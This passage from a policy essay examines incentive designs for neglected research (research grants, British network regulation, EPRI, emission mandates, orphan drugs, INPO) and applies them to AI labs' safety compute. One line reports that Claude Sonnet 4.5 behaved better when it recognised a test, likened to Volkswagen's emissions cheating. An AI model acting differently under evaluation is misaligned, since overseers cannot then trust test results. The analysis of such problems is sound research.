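| First result, second result | Chance with the new method | Chance with the familiar method | Pay to encourage the new method | Pay to encourage the familiar method |
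|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 33% | 25% | $65,000 | $100,000 |
| Success, failure | 9% | 25% | $0 | $60,000 |
| Failure, success | 29% | 25% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Failure, failure | 29% | 25% | $0 | $0 |

A success followed by a failure usually means that the researcher stayed with a familiar method, so an employer who wants exploration pays nothing for that outcome. If a new method is very likely to fail at first, an early failure can be better evidence of exploration than two successes, and the employer may do best to pay for the failure itself.

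The employer must also be able to commit at the start to pay for both periods. In this example, no series of one-period contracts would persuade the researcher to try the new method. A bonus for early success is easier to earn with the familiar method, and a bonus for early failure is easiest to earn by doing nothing. Dismissing people after an early failure deters idleness but also pushes researchers towards the familiar method. Manso recommends giving researchers prompt feedback, rather than leaving them alone, so that they can drop a method that isn't working.

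In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, rewards should be weak for work that is hard to measure. In Manso's model, the employer can measure every success perfectly but should still wait before paying for it. The model is therefore a good guide to safety research that takes years but ends in a clear result. It is less helpful for research on hidden misalignment, where the model's second period may end without anyone knowing whether the method worked.

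### Howard Hughes investigators

American biomedical scientists mostly rely on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A standard grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist who has little to show at the end may not get another. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, funds people instead of projects. At the time of the main study, it appointed scientists for five years, encouraged them to change direction if they saw something better, and was fairly lenient at the first review. Scientists it did not reappoint received reduced funding for two more years.

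Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who won prestigious prizes early in their careers but worked on ordinary NIH grants. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from their earlier record, then gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher chance, so that one with a 50% chance might count four times as much as one with a 20% chance. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments, so that a lasting difference in productivity between the groups would not distort the result.

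The appointments were associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most highly cited 1%. The investigators also had 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. Since total output rose by about as much, they do not seem to have failed at a higher rate. Their research also moved into new topics, as one would expect if the longer horizon encouraged exploration.

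The main doubt is about selection, because the institute tries to pick scientists who are about to do something important, and its reviewers may have noticed promise that did not show in publication records. If so, some of the 96% would have happened without the appointment. Investigators also received generous funding and considerable prestige, and the study cannot separate the effect of these from the effect of patience. Since the institute chose people who had already succeeded under ordinary grants, the study's results are weak evidence of how a long appointment would affect an untested researcher.

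An AI lab could copy the institute's long appointments more easily than its investigators' independence. The investigators worked at universities, where no product team could reclaim their laboratories.

### British electricity networks

Britain broke up and privatised its state electricity industry around 1990. According to *Electricity Sector Liberalisation and Innovation* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2009), the planners paid little attention to research because they assumed that private owners would invest in it more efficiently. Research spending fell heavily instead. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005) showed that economists' work on innovation had predicted the decline before the reform.

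The companies that own the local wires remained monopolies, so a regulator, now called Ofgem, limits what they can charge. By the early 2000s they were spending less than 0.1% of their turnover on research, compared with an average of 2.5% across British industry, according to Ofgem's *Regulatory Impact Assessment for Registered Power Zones and the Innovation Funding Incentive* (2004). One leading research supplier's income from these companies had fallen by 85% since 1990. British Gas Trading (2003) objected that the networks showed little sign of lacking innovation, since their costs had fallen much faster than those of the rest of the economy.

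Ofgem thought its own price controls were partly to blame. A company that cut its costs kept the savings for about five years, after which the regulator passed them on to customers. Ofgem gave the example of a project that costs £5 million over five years and then saves £1 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 6.5%, the project is worth £3.6 million to a company that keeps all the savings, but a company that keeps only the first five years' savings loses £1.1 million and will probably not start it.

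The company in this example knows exactly what the project will return and turns it down because most of the return will go to someone else, much as a drug company avoids a long trial that would use up its patent. Ofgem was therefore correcting a spillover problem more than a fear of risk, although the networks also complained that they bore the cost of failures.

Limits on project length could rule out valuable research. A group of network companies had spent seven years and £130,000 developing a device for finding faults in underground cables, and the estimated saving from using it across the country was £47 million a year. By 2004, the companies' rules for joint research limited projects to three years, so they would no longer have started this one.

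The Innovation Funding Incentive, which Ofgem introduced in 2005, let a network company charge its customers for most of the cost of approved research, up to 0.5% of its revenue. The share it could pass on started at 90% and fell to 70% by 2010. Ofgem had first proposed 50% to 75%, which the companies considered too low (replies summarised in Ofgem 2003). Ofgem gives an example of a project that, with 80% of the cost passed on, is worth £2.1 million to the company and £1.6 million to customers.

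Ofgem chose a "use it or lose it" research allowance over two simpler designs. Repaying companies only after a project succeeded would have left them with too much of the risk, and giving them an ordinary allowance in advance would have let them skip the research and keep the money as profit. Companies also had to pay part of each project's cost and publish a research report every year, and Ofgem could audit them. These conditions matter because a company that can charge customers for 80% or 90% of its research has a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as research.

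Spending rose from 0.08% of revenue in the scheme's first six months to 0.33%, or £12.1 million, in 2007/8, according to Ofgem's *Reports by Distribution Network Operators (DNOs) on Innovation Funding Incentive (IFI)* (2009). It fell to £10.9 million the next year, and only one company had reached the limit, according to the 2010 edition. The others therefore left part of their allowance unused, even though they would have had to pay perhaps a quarter of that spending themselves.

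Ofgem then offered far more through its Low Carbon Networks Fund, which made up to £500 million available between 2010 and 2015 to try out new technology and new ways of running the networks. The money again came from customers' bills. Companies chose the smaller projects themselves and competed for funding for the larger ones. Ofgem could also reward a project that taught the industry something useful even if it did not deliver the expected benefits, which is close to Manso's advice about failure.

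Pöyry's *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016), which Ofgem commissioned, found that the fund had provided only about £250 million by the end. The networks' innovation teams had grown from 27 technical staff to 90, but the companies' other research spending, most of it supported by the older incentive, had stayed roughly flat. The new money had not displaced the old, which is a good sign, but it had not led the companies to spend more of their own either. Pöyry concluded that innovation was not yet a core part of their business.

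A comparison within the industry suggests that the protected money increased research spending. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) found that the fund would raise the local networks' research spending far above its pre-privatisation level. Research at the main generation and transmission companies, which the fund did not cover, had recovered little. The comparison is imperfect because transmission companies could use the older incentive from 2007, and foreign companies had bought much of Britain's generation and did their research elsewhere.

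It is less clear that the money paid for the kind of research that had disappeared. The companies that succeeded the state industry had almost stopped patenting, and the new funding did not change that. Jamasb and Pollitt explain that the projects mostly tested ideas and equipment that were close to market, and that manufacturers owned the technology. Patent counts miss much of the value of trials, but the pattern resembles crowding out within a protected budget, because the companies still preferred research with near-term results even though Ofgem had fixed the amount.

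The benefits are mostly forecasts. Pöyry estimated that the projects had so far returned about a third of their cost, but that future net benefits could reach 4.5 to 6.5 times the cost. It assumed that 20% of the benefits the companies reported would have happened anyway. That figure came from the judgement of academic experts, and Pöyry called it very uncertain. Earlier that year, Citizens Advice, which represents consumers, wrote in *Reviewing the benefits of the Low Carbon Networks Fund* (2016) that "the jury is still out" on whether the schemes that had replaced the fund were working adequately.

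Ofgem summarised the net benefits as about £1 billion if only the companies that ran the trials adopted the results, and £4.8 billion to £8.1 billion if every network in Britain did. On those figures, around four-fifths or more of the value depends on sharing the results with other networks. Yet Pöyry found that the companies needed to share more of what they had learned, particularly from failed projects.

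Companies again applied for less than the £90 million limit, requesting £46.8 million and winning £33 million, Utility Week reported. John Scott, a consultant it interviewed, said there was no shortage of projects and blamed bureaucracy and a lack of staff. Ofgem responded by planning to cut the annual budget to £70 million, according to Networks' *Ofgem to cut electricity innovation budget by £20m* (2016). Jamasb and Pollitt had warned that a sudden increase in funding might achieve little at first, because an industry needs years to rebuild its ability to do research. An AI lab that suddenly doubled its safety compute could have the same problem if it had too few experienced researchers to use it.

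### The Electric Power Research Institute

In November 1965, a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada cut off power to about 30 million people and drew attention to how little the electricity industry spent on research. In the early 1970s, senators proposed a federal agency for electricity research, paid for by a tax on electricity. In 1972, partly to prevent this, American utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit organisation that they would fund jointly and govern themselves.

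The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) dealt with the spillover problem by spreading the cost of research among its members. A better boiler or a safer valve is useful to every utility, so no single utility had much reason to pay for the research alone. Members paid dues that depended on their size, and state regulators generally let them recover the dues through customers' bills.

The arrangement proved useful after March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. That spring EPRI set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which reconstructed the accident and searched other plants' records for warnings. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977. The operators there had noticed in time, but the lesson had not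 reached Three Mile Island. The centre went on to screen reports from across the industry for similar events, a task it shared with the nuclear utilities' new inspection body. The nuclear regulator now required utilities to prove that their relief and safety valves worked, so EPRI tested full-sized valves on their behalf.

It is hard to say how much safer this made the plants, because regulation, training and inspection all changed at about the same time. But utilities that already had a joint research institute could start work within weeks, and they could all use the same study of the valves.

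Membership in EPRI was voluntary, so utilities could free-ride. Suppose ten utilities each pay $1 million a year, and every dollar of research saves each of them 20 cents. Each saves $2 million, for a net gain of $1 million. A utility that leaves but can still use the results saves $1.8 million and pays nothing, so it comes out $800,000 ahead. If all ten leave, each loses its net gain of $1 million a year. EPRI could keep its reports from nonmembers, but it could not stop manufacturers from selling them equipment that EPRI's research had improved.

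While regulators let utilities add EPRI dues to customers' bills, a utility's shareholders saved very little if it left. Competition changed this in the 1990s. A utility that expected to compete on price could keep what it saved on dues, and it had less reason to pay for research that would also help its new rivals. Jamasb and Pollitt cite a study by Sanyal and Cohen of 195 American utilities between 1990 and 2000, which found that deregulation reduced their research spending. EPRI's income from members also fell, and it began to let them pay for only the programmes they wanted instead of the whole portfolio. This made membership easier to justify but left less support for long-term research, which few members would choose on their own.

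### Control, duration and sharing

The arrangements differ most in what the people under short-term pressure could do with the money.

| | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | British network schemes | EPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The charity's endowment | Electricity customers | Member utilities, which could often charge customers |
| Who chooses the research | The scientists | The companies, and Ofgem for the largest projects | EPRI, with growing influence from individual members |
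| How long the money is safe | Five years, often renewed | Until the end of a price control, usually five years | As long as members keep paying |
| Must results be shared? | Scientists normally publish | Yes, though companies did it unevenly | With members, and only partly with others |

A network company could decline research money from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, but could not keep it as profit, and a university could not move a Howard Hughes investigator's funding to another department. Members of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) could withdraw their funding, and many did when electricity markets opened to competition. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was weaker than any of these, because the executives who made it also decided whether to deliver the compute, and nobody outside the company could force them to.

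Taking control of a research budget away from managers does not by itself produce long-term research. Ofgem protected British energy companies' research money well, but the companies still chose the projects and mostly ran trials that would finish within a few years. The Howard Hughes scientists had both secure money and the freedom to choose their projects, and they did move into new topics. If premature reviews hold back exploratory safety research, a lab would learn more from Howard Hughes than from Ofgem. If the problem is that rivals share the benefit of the research, long appointments inside one lab won't fix it, and a joint fund like EPRI makes more sense.

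A joint fund is easier to sustain when its members do not compete. Each British network had its own territory, so it lost nothing by telling the others what it had learned. AI labs compete with each other, more like American utilities after deregulation. The labs could probably pool money for tests of hidden misalignment, since no lab expects to win customers with a better test. They would find it much harder to share something like RLHF, which began as safety research and became part of the product.

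## Rules and rewards that made neglected research pay in other industries

A joint fund spreads the cost of research but doesn't change what the results are worth to each company. Governments and industries have sometimes tried to change that value by banning the sale of products that miss a target, rewarding neglected work, or making companies bear more of the cost of accidents.

### A deadline for cleaner cars

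American carmakers knew of a promising way to clean exhaust long before they used it. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes a 1957 report by engineers from a joint industry committee on catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in exhaust into less harmful gases. The engineers thought converters were the best available method for controlling hydrocarbons but warned not to expect them in cars soon. Carmakers had little to gain from finishing the work, because a customer who bought a converter would have shared the cleaner air with everyone else.

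California's first attempt to speed up the development of exhaust controls, a 1963 law, gave carmakers a reason to delay, because the state could require controls only after certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers, and in August the carmakers announced that they would have their own devices ready for the 1966 models. They used none of the outside suppliers' devices. According to an article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), many independent developers then left the field because they considered the California process too unreliable to justify investment.

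In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976, although no production car could yet do so. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls this approach technology forcing. The regulator sets a limit and a date but leaves the method open, relying on technology that has worked in experiments but is not yet ready for wide commercial use.

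A company could not sell a model until tests showed that it would stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The 1970 law also raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000, according to the U.S. Code. Each car counted as a separate offence, so selling 100,000 illegal cars could cost a company $1 billion.

The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, could suspend the limits for only one year, and only if he found, among other things, that the company had tried in good faith and that effective technology was not available. He refused the first requests in May 1972. Four American manufacturers took him to court, and the judges told him to reconsider and to treat wrongly refusing a suspension as more dangerous than wrongly granting one. In his second decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental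 Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he estimated from test data that General Motors could meet the 1975 limits on at least 93% of its sales and Ford on 55%, while Chrysler could not count on meeting them with any of its cars.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
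|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limit for 1975 (1976 for nitrogen oxides) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim limit for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Outcome after further delays | Original limit from 1980 | Original limit from 1981 | Relaxed to 1.0, from 1981 |

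California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Every company would have to learn to mass-produce converters and fit them to the cars it sold there, but a fault in the new production lines would not halt the whole industry. Limiting the requirement to California also made the threat to enforce it easier to believe. Ruckelshaus could plausibly keep a few Chrysler models out of the state, whereas banning all of Chrysler's cars nationwide would have put a major employer out of business.

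Carmakers adopted the converters quickly. According to the National Research Council, the share of new cars without one fell from 100% for 1974 models to about 17% for 1975 models. The government also had to make unleaded petrol available, because lead ruins the catalyst and carmakers did not control the fuel. A rule gains defenders inside the industry once some companies have paid to meet it. General Motors had spent about $215 million developing converters, by an outside estimate that Dexter cites, when it told Congress in 1973 that they were ready. Ford and Chrysler asked for a freeze at the 1974 limits.

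Suppliers and foreign rivals also made it harder to claim that the limits were unreachable. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, announced in 1972 that one of its converters had met the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles, though Ford objected that the test had used unusually pure fuel and oil. Chrysler then dropped Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard's officials said this was punishment for speaking out, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic. In early 1975 a General Motors vice-president called the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, "a theoretical possibility". The following year a Volvo fitted with one met even the original 1976 limits, emitting 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Volvo wanted an advantage in the American market while Swedish labour costs were rising.

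Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022) report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles now emit over 99% less pollution per mile than when standards began in 1967.

### Patents and credible enforcement

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, looked for evidence of research itself, rather than just the fitting of converters to cars, by collecting 2,098 US patents on car emission controls that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade, as Congress and the EPA postponed the deadlines. Applications stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s and rose again around the time of the next strict law, in 1990.

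Lee and colleagues then estimated how closely patenting followed the strictness of the rules, which they measured by the cost of the control devices a car needed. They found a clear link in 1970–73 and a weaker one in 1990–93, for both carmakers and suppliers. For 1978–81, after Congress had relaxed the timetable, the link was slightly negative. Total patenting on cars did not explain the pattern. The cost of devices is an imperfect measure of strictness, since it depends partly on what companies invent, but the timing of the two surges is hard to explain without the laws. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether companies funded the extra work by cutting other research, so the rules may have displaced some of that research.

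A similar rule for airbags had a very different outcome. In 1970 the government's road-safety agency ordered carmakers to provide automatic crash protection for front-seat passengers from July 1973. General Motors offered airbags on some 1974 to 1976 models but stopped after selling only about 10,000 cars with them. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, note that airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They argue that politics and the regulatory process explain the difference, not the cost or complexity of the technology. The road-safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA needed Congress to approve any delay beyond one year, so carmakers had more to gain from pressing the road-safety agency for delays.

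Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this explanation gives too little weight to the technologies themselves and to the work carmakers and suppliers had to do together. They also found that patenting on car safety rose when safety rules became more costly to meet. The airbag rule may therefore have encouraged invention without getting airbags into cars. Carmakers did not install airbags widely until the late 1980s, largely because customers had become more willing to pay for safety.

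A company may also skip the research if it doubts that regulators will enforce the rule. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a summary of Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), which suggests that General Motors and Ford invested heavily while Chrysler may have held back because it didn't expect regulators to enforce the Act. Suppose the research costs $200 million, and a company that isn't ready loses $1 billion in sales if the rule is enforced. The research pays only if the company thinks the chance of enforcement is above 20%. A large company can also lower that chance by staying unprepared, because the government then has to choose between delaying the rule and closing factories.

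Technology forcing also needs a technology that is nearly ready. Engineers had been testing catalytic converters for more than a decade before 1970, and the remaining problems were durability, fuel and mass production. California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles went beyond what carmakers could deliver at a reasonable price, and the state had to scale it back. A National Academies paper calls the requirement a good example of overreach.

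### Rewards for rare-disease drugs

A drug for a rare disease can cost as much to develop as one for a common disease but has far fewer buyers. In 1983, Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act to reward companies that develop drugs for diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* lists rewards including seven years of exclusive sales after approval, tax credits worth up to half the cost of clinical trials, research grants, and a waiver of application fees, which exceeded $1 million by 2008.

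The tax credit lowers the cost of developing a drug whether or not the drug works, while the exclusivity rewards only drugs that succeed. The exclusivity period starts at approval, so a long trial doesn't shorten it the way it shortens the remaining life of a patent, even when there is no surrogate endpoint to make the trial faster.

Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, counted new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act led to a significant and lasting increase in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but only a one-time addition to the stock of drugs in development for the rarest. Yin argues that this is because a tax credit does not increase a drug's revenue.

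Suppose trials of a drug cost $40 million, or $20 million after the credit. If the company expects to earn $30 million from the drug before trial costs, the credit turns a $10 million loss into a $10 million profit. If it expects to earn only $5 million because the disease is much rarer, it still loses $15 million with the credit. Even if a longer period of exclusive sales doubled that $5 million, the company would lose $10 million. The Act therefore works best for diseases that were already close to being profitable, and does the least for the patients companies had neglected most.

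Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States*, found that the Orphan Drug Act's seven years of exclusivity had added only modestly to the time for which drugs were protected from competition. One likely reason is that the exclusivity runs alongside any patent. It adds nothing if the patent has ten years left at approval, four years if the patent has three left, and the full seven if there is no patent. Drug companies still commonly describe the exclusivity as the Act's most important benefit.

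Better sales prospects have encouraged other neglected medical research. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that companies began more vaccine trials after US health agencies adopted policies that raised the expected return on vaccines, according to Lee and colleagues' study of car patents.

Any reward for a category of research gives companies a reason to stretch the category. A disease with 600,000 patients doesn't qualify under the Act, but four subtypes with 150,000 patients each would. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006, an earlier draft) found that companies had developed drugs for "new" rare diseases defined by subdividing familiar ones. Companies may then also sell a drug approved for one subtype to patients with the others.

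A review titled *The US Orphan Drug Act* counted 352 approved orphan drugs, about a third of them for cancer. At least 9% had become blockbusters, drugs that sell more than $1 billion a year, and two-thirds of those had orphan status for two or more diseases. At least 14 were discontinued products that companies had brought back as orphan drugs. These figures do not show how much of the spending was wasteful, because subtypes of a cancer can need different treatments and an old drug that works for a rare disease is useful to people who have it. The review called for reform but supported keeping the seven years of exclusivity.

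### Nuclear plants that answer for one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities had a financial reason to care how other utilities ran their plants. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that 100 planned reactors were cancelled after the accident and no new licence was issued for 32 years. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, but the accident damaged companies that had nothing to do with it.

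The utilities set up INPO that year to inspect plants, accredit training, analyse incidents and help struggling plants. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives as a group, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

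Insurance adds to the pressure. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own liability insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the federal regulator, writes that this makes the plants one another's insurers. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it.

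Suppose an accident at one plant would cost its owner $2 billion and each of 49 other companies $100 million, through insurance payments, stricter rules and public hostility. A repair that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $20 million to the owner but $69 million to the whole industry. If the repair costs $40 million, the owner has no financial reason to make it, but the other companies have reason to insist on it and can do so through inspections and insurance.

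Peer pressure alone has sometimes been too weak. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. When a White House commission considered a similar body for the oil industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

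INPO mostly spreads practices that already work, while most of the industry's joint technical research takes place at the Electric Power Research Institute. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement since 1979 is due to INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who speaks for INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff and names the research institute and the industry's mutual insurer among the others that helped.

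### When an idle plant costs a million dollars a day

Private companies bought about half of America's commercial reactors to sell electricity at market prices, and many people expected safety to suffer. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at these plants with changes at plants that stayed with price-regulated utilities. If fires fell from four to two at the sold plants and from four to three at the others over the same period, this method would attribute a fall of one to the sale.

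Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also produced more electricity. Hausman (2011), in an earlier version of the study, argued that profit-seeking owners would work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, or $29 million a month, and most of its costs continue when it is idle. Suppose $3 million of maintenance lowers the chance of a month-long breakdown from 20% to 5%. On average, this saves $4.3 million in lost revenue, so an owner who bears the whole loss should do the maintenance. A regulated utility that can pass two-thirds of the loss on to its customers saves only $1.4 million, which is less than the maintenance costs, so it has no financial reason to do it.

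This works because many faults that stop a reactor also make it less safe. It does not work for, say, a broken backup pump needed only in an emergency, since the plant can keep selling electricity without it. Stopping the plant to repair the pump costs the owner nearly $1 million a day, so the owner has a financial reason to wait. If the regulator inspects backup equipment and can close the plant over neglected repairs, the broken pump threatens sales too.

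Hausman's finding is also an average. A regulated utility sold the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts in 1999, and in 2015 the plant's federal rating fell to one step above an ordered shutdown. The regulator then required 12,000 hours of inspections in a year, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Years of issues at Pilgrim nuclear plant*. Hausman (2014) noted in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that some ageing plants might have trouble staying profitable. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less to lose from a shutdown and less time to benefit from repairs. Severe accidents are also too rare for a study of ordinary safety records to establish much about them.

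### What each measure needed

Only the first two of the measures in the table clearly increased research.

| | What changed for the company | What followed | What made it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | It could not sell cars that exceeded the limits | Patents and new technology, then wide use | A pollutant that anyone could measure, a nearly workable idea, and a regulator able to block sales |
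| Orphan Drug Act | Trials cost less and a success earned more | More clinical trials, mainly for the less rare diseases | Patients who could be counted and proof that a drug worked |
| INPO | Other companies could see and penalise bad practice | Inspections, training and shared lessons | Accidents that hurt every member, and a regulator able to close plants |
| Sale of reactors | The owner bore more of the cost of an idle plant | More reliable operation and better safety records | Faults that interrupted sales |

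No company in these cases had to find out whether a hidden danger existed. Carmakers knew which gases to remove, and a drug company knew which patients it was trying to help. Researchers looking for hidden misalignment have no such clear target, and even the car tests could be cheated. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test.

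A reward is safer than a deadline when nobody knows whether a solution exists. If no company finds a treatment for a rare disease, the government grants no exclusivity and loses only the grants and tax credits. But when companies can't meet a deadline, the government has to stop sales or back down, and each time it backs down, companies have a reason to doubt the next deadline. A reward still requires someone who can judge whether a solution works. For the Orphan Drug Act, the government could use regulators who already judged whether drugs worked.

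## Compute shares, disclosure and governance for AI labs

Nobody can yet judge an AI safety method as reliably as drug regulators can judge a drug. Most current proposals for AI labs would therefore regulate the compute a lab gives to each kind of work, which is easier to measure.

### Minimum shares of compute

The most specific proposal comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters wrote in about a week in August 2026. One of its options would require every American frontier company to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

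Slowing capability progress is as important an effect of the plan as funding safety research. If a company cut capability research from half its compute to 5%, with the same research labour, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would run at about 35% of its former speed. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also help capability as much as another 5% of the company's compute would, which raises the figure to 48%.

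A 25% minimum would also greatly increase safety's share of compute. Anthropic's 6% was a share of its research compute. If research took 40% to 60% of the company's total compute, safety had 2.4% to 3.6% of the total, and the minimum would multiply that by seven to ten. British electricity networks left much of a smaller increase in funding unspent. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5% and raise the minimum later, but for a different reason. If a company secretly spent the whole 5% on capability, it would do little harm.

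Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, to discourage them from disguising capability research as safety research. Suppose a capability experiment costs $50 million in compute. Its result is worth $100 million to a company that keeps it secret, but only $20 million if every rival can read it. The company would lose $30 million by running the experiment on its published safety compute, so it has no reason to do so. The spillovers that discourage companies from doing research would here keep capability work out of the safety budget.

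But publication might lead safety researchers to avoid experimenting with the company's best code for fear of leaking it, which would make their results less informative about its real models. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. A company could also get around the 70% share for customers by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its model and counting that firm as a customer. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

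The case for a safety minimum depends on labs otherwise spending too little, as they would under both the first and third views. If they underspend because of rivalry, a rule that binds every American lab removes much of the problem, though Chinese labs would remain outside it. If they underspend because managers prefer measurable returns, those managers could still fill the 25% with quick tests.

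The minimum share for safety could backfire if scaling pays for safety research, because a large share of a budget that has stopped growing can soon be worth less than a small share of one that keeps growing. The 70% reserved for customers is meant to protect revenue, but customers might not keep paying for models that improve slowly.

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with several outside organisations estimating each company's risk. A company could then advance quickly if it could show that this was safe. But the group concedes that a ceiling might not encourage enough long-run safety research. The regulation itself would favour work with quick results, because a new monitor can lower this month's risk estimate while an interpretability project may have no effect on the estimate for three years.

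IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests waiting for evidence of serious risk before intervening. If automated AI research passed a set threshold, labs would be given incentives to move resources from the dangerous activities to customers or to safety. This avoids slowing a lab that poses little danger. It suits safety work that more compute can speed up immediately, but it would leave little time for slower research.

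### Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

A minimum share for safety research doesn't specify whether the extra compute should come from capability research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in a model of a single lab. The lab starts with AI that can fully automate programming and, at full speed, takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts. Half of its compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

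The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. At full speed the chance is 75%, which Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Each month S grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½·√(s/5%))

where s is safety's share of compute. The first half stands for what the lab learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. With a 5% share, S reaches 1.55 after 18 months and removes 79% of the danger the lab would otherwise face at that point. With a 14.8% share it reaches 2.11 and removes 88%.

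The compute for that increase comes from customers' share. Gan measures the value of customers' services by the square root of the compute they receive, adjusted for the quality of the model. A regulator limits their loss to 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Keeping the other 88.5% takes 0.885², or about 78.3%, of the original compute, so customers' share can fall from 45% to about 35.2%, and the other 9.8 percentage points can go to safety research. Capability research keeps its 50%, so the change does not delay new models.

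| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

All three safety increases reduce the value to customers by the same amount. Spending early works better because the knowledge protects the lab for longer, and because a given share of compute is worth less to customers while the lab's total compute is small and its models are weaker. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the best of the three increases cut it to about 14%.

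Taking compute from capability research also delays the lab's progress, so it knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it is exposed to the dangers of each level for longer. In the baseline, the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

But customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when the lab finishes its capability research. Which source causes the smaller loss therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. The figures below start from the plan that gives safety 14.8% throughout, and their units are meaningful only for comparison.

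| Source of the next unit of safety compute | Danger removed | Services lost | Danger removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.3 | 39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it later frees | 4.1 | 66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 4.1 | 37 | 0.111 |

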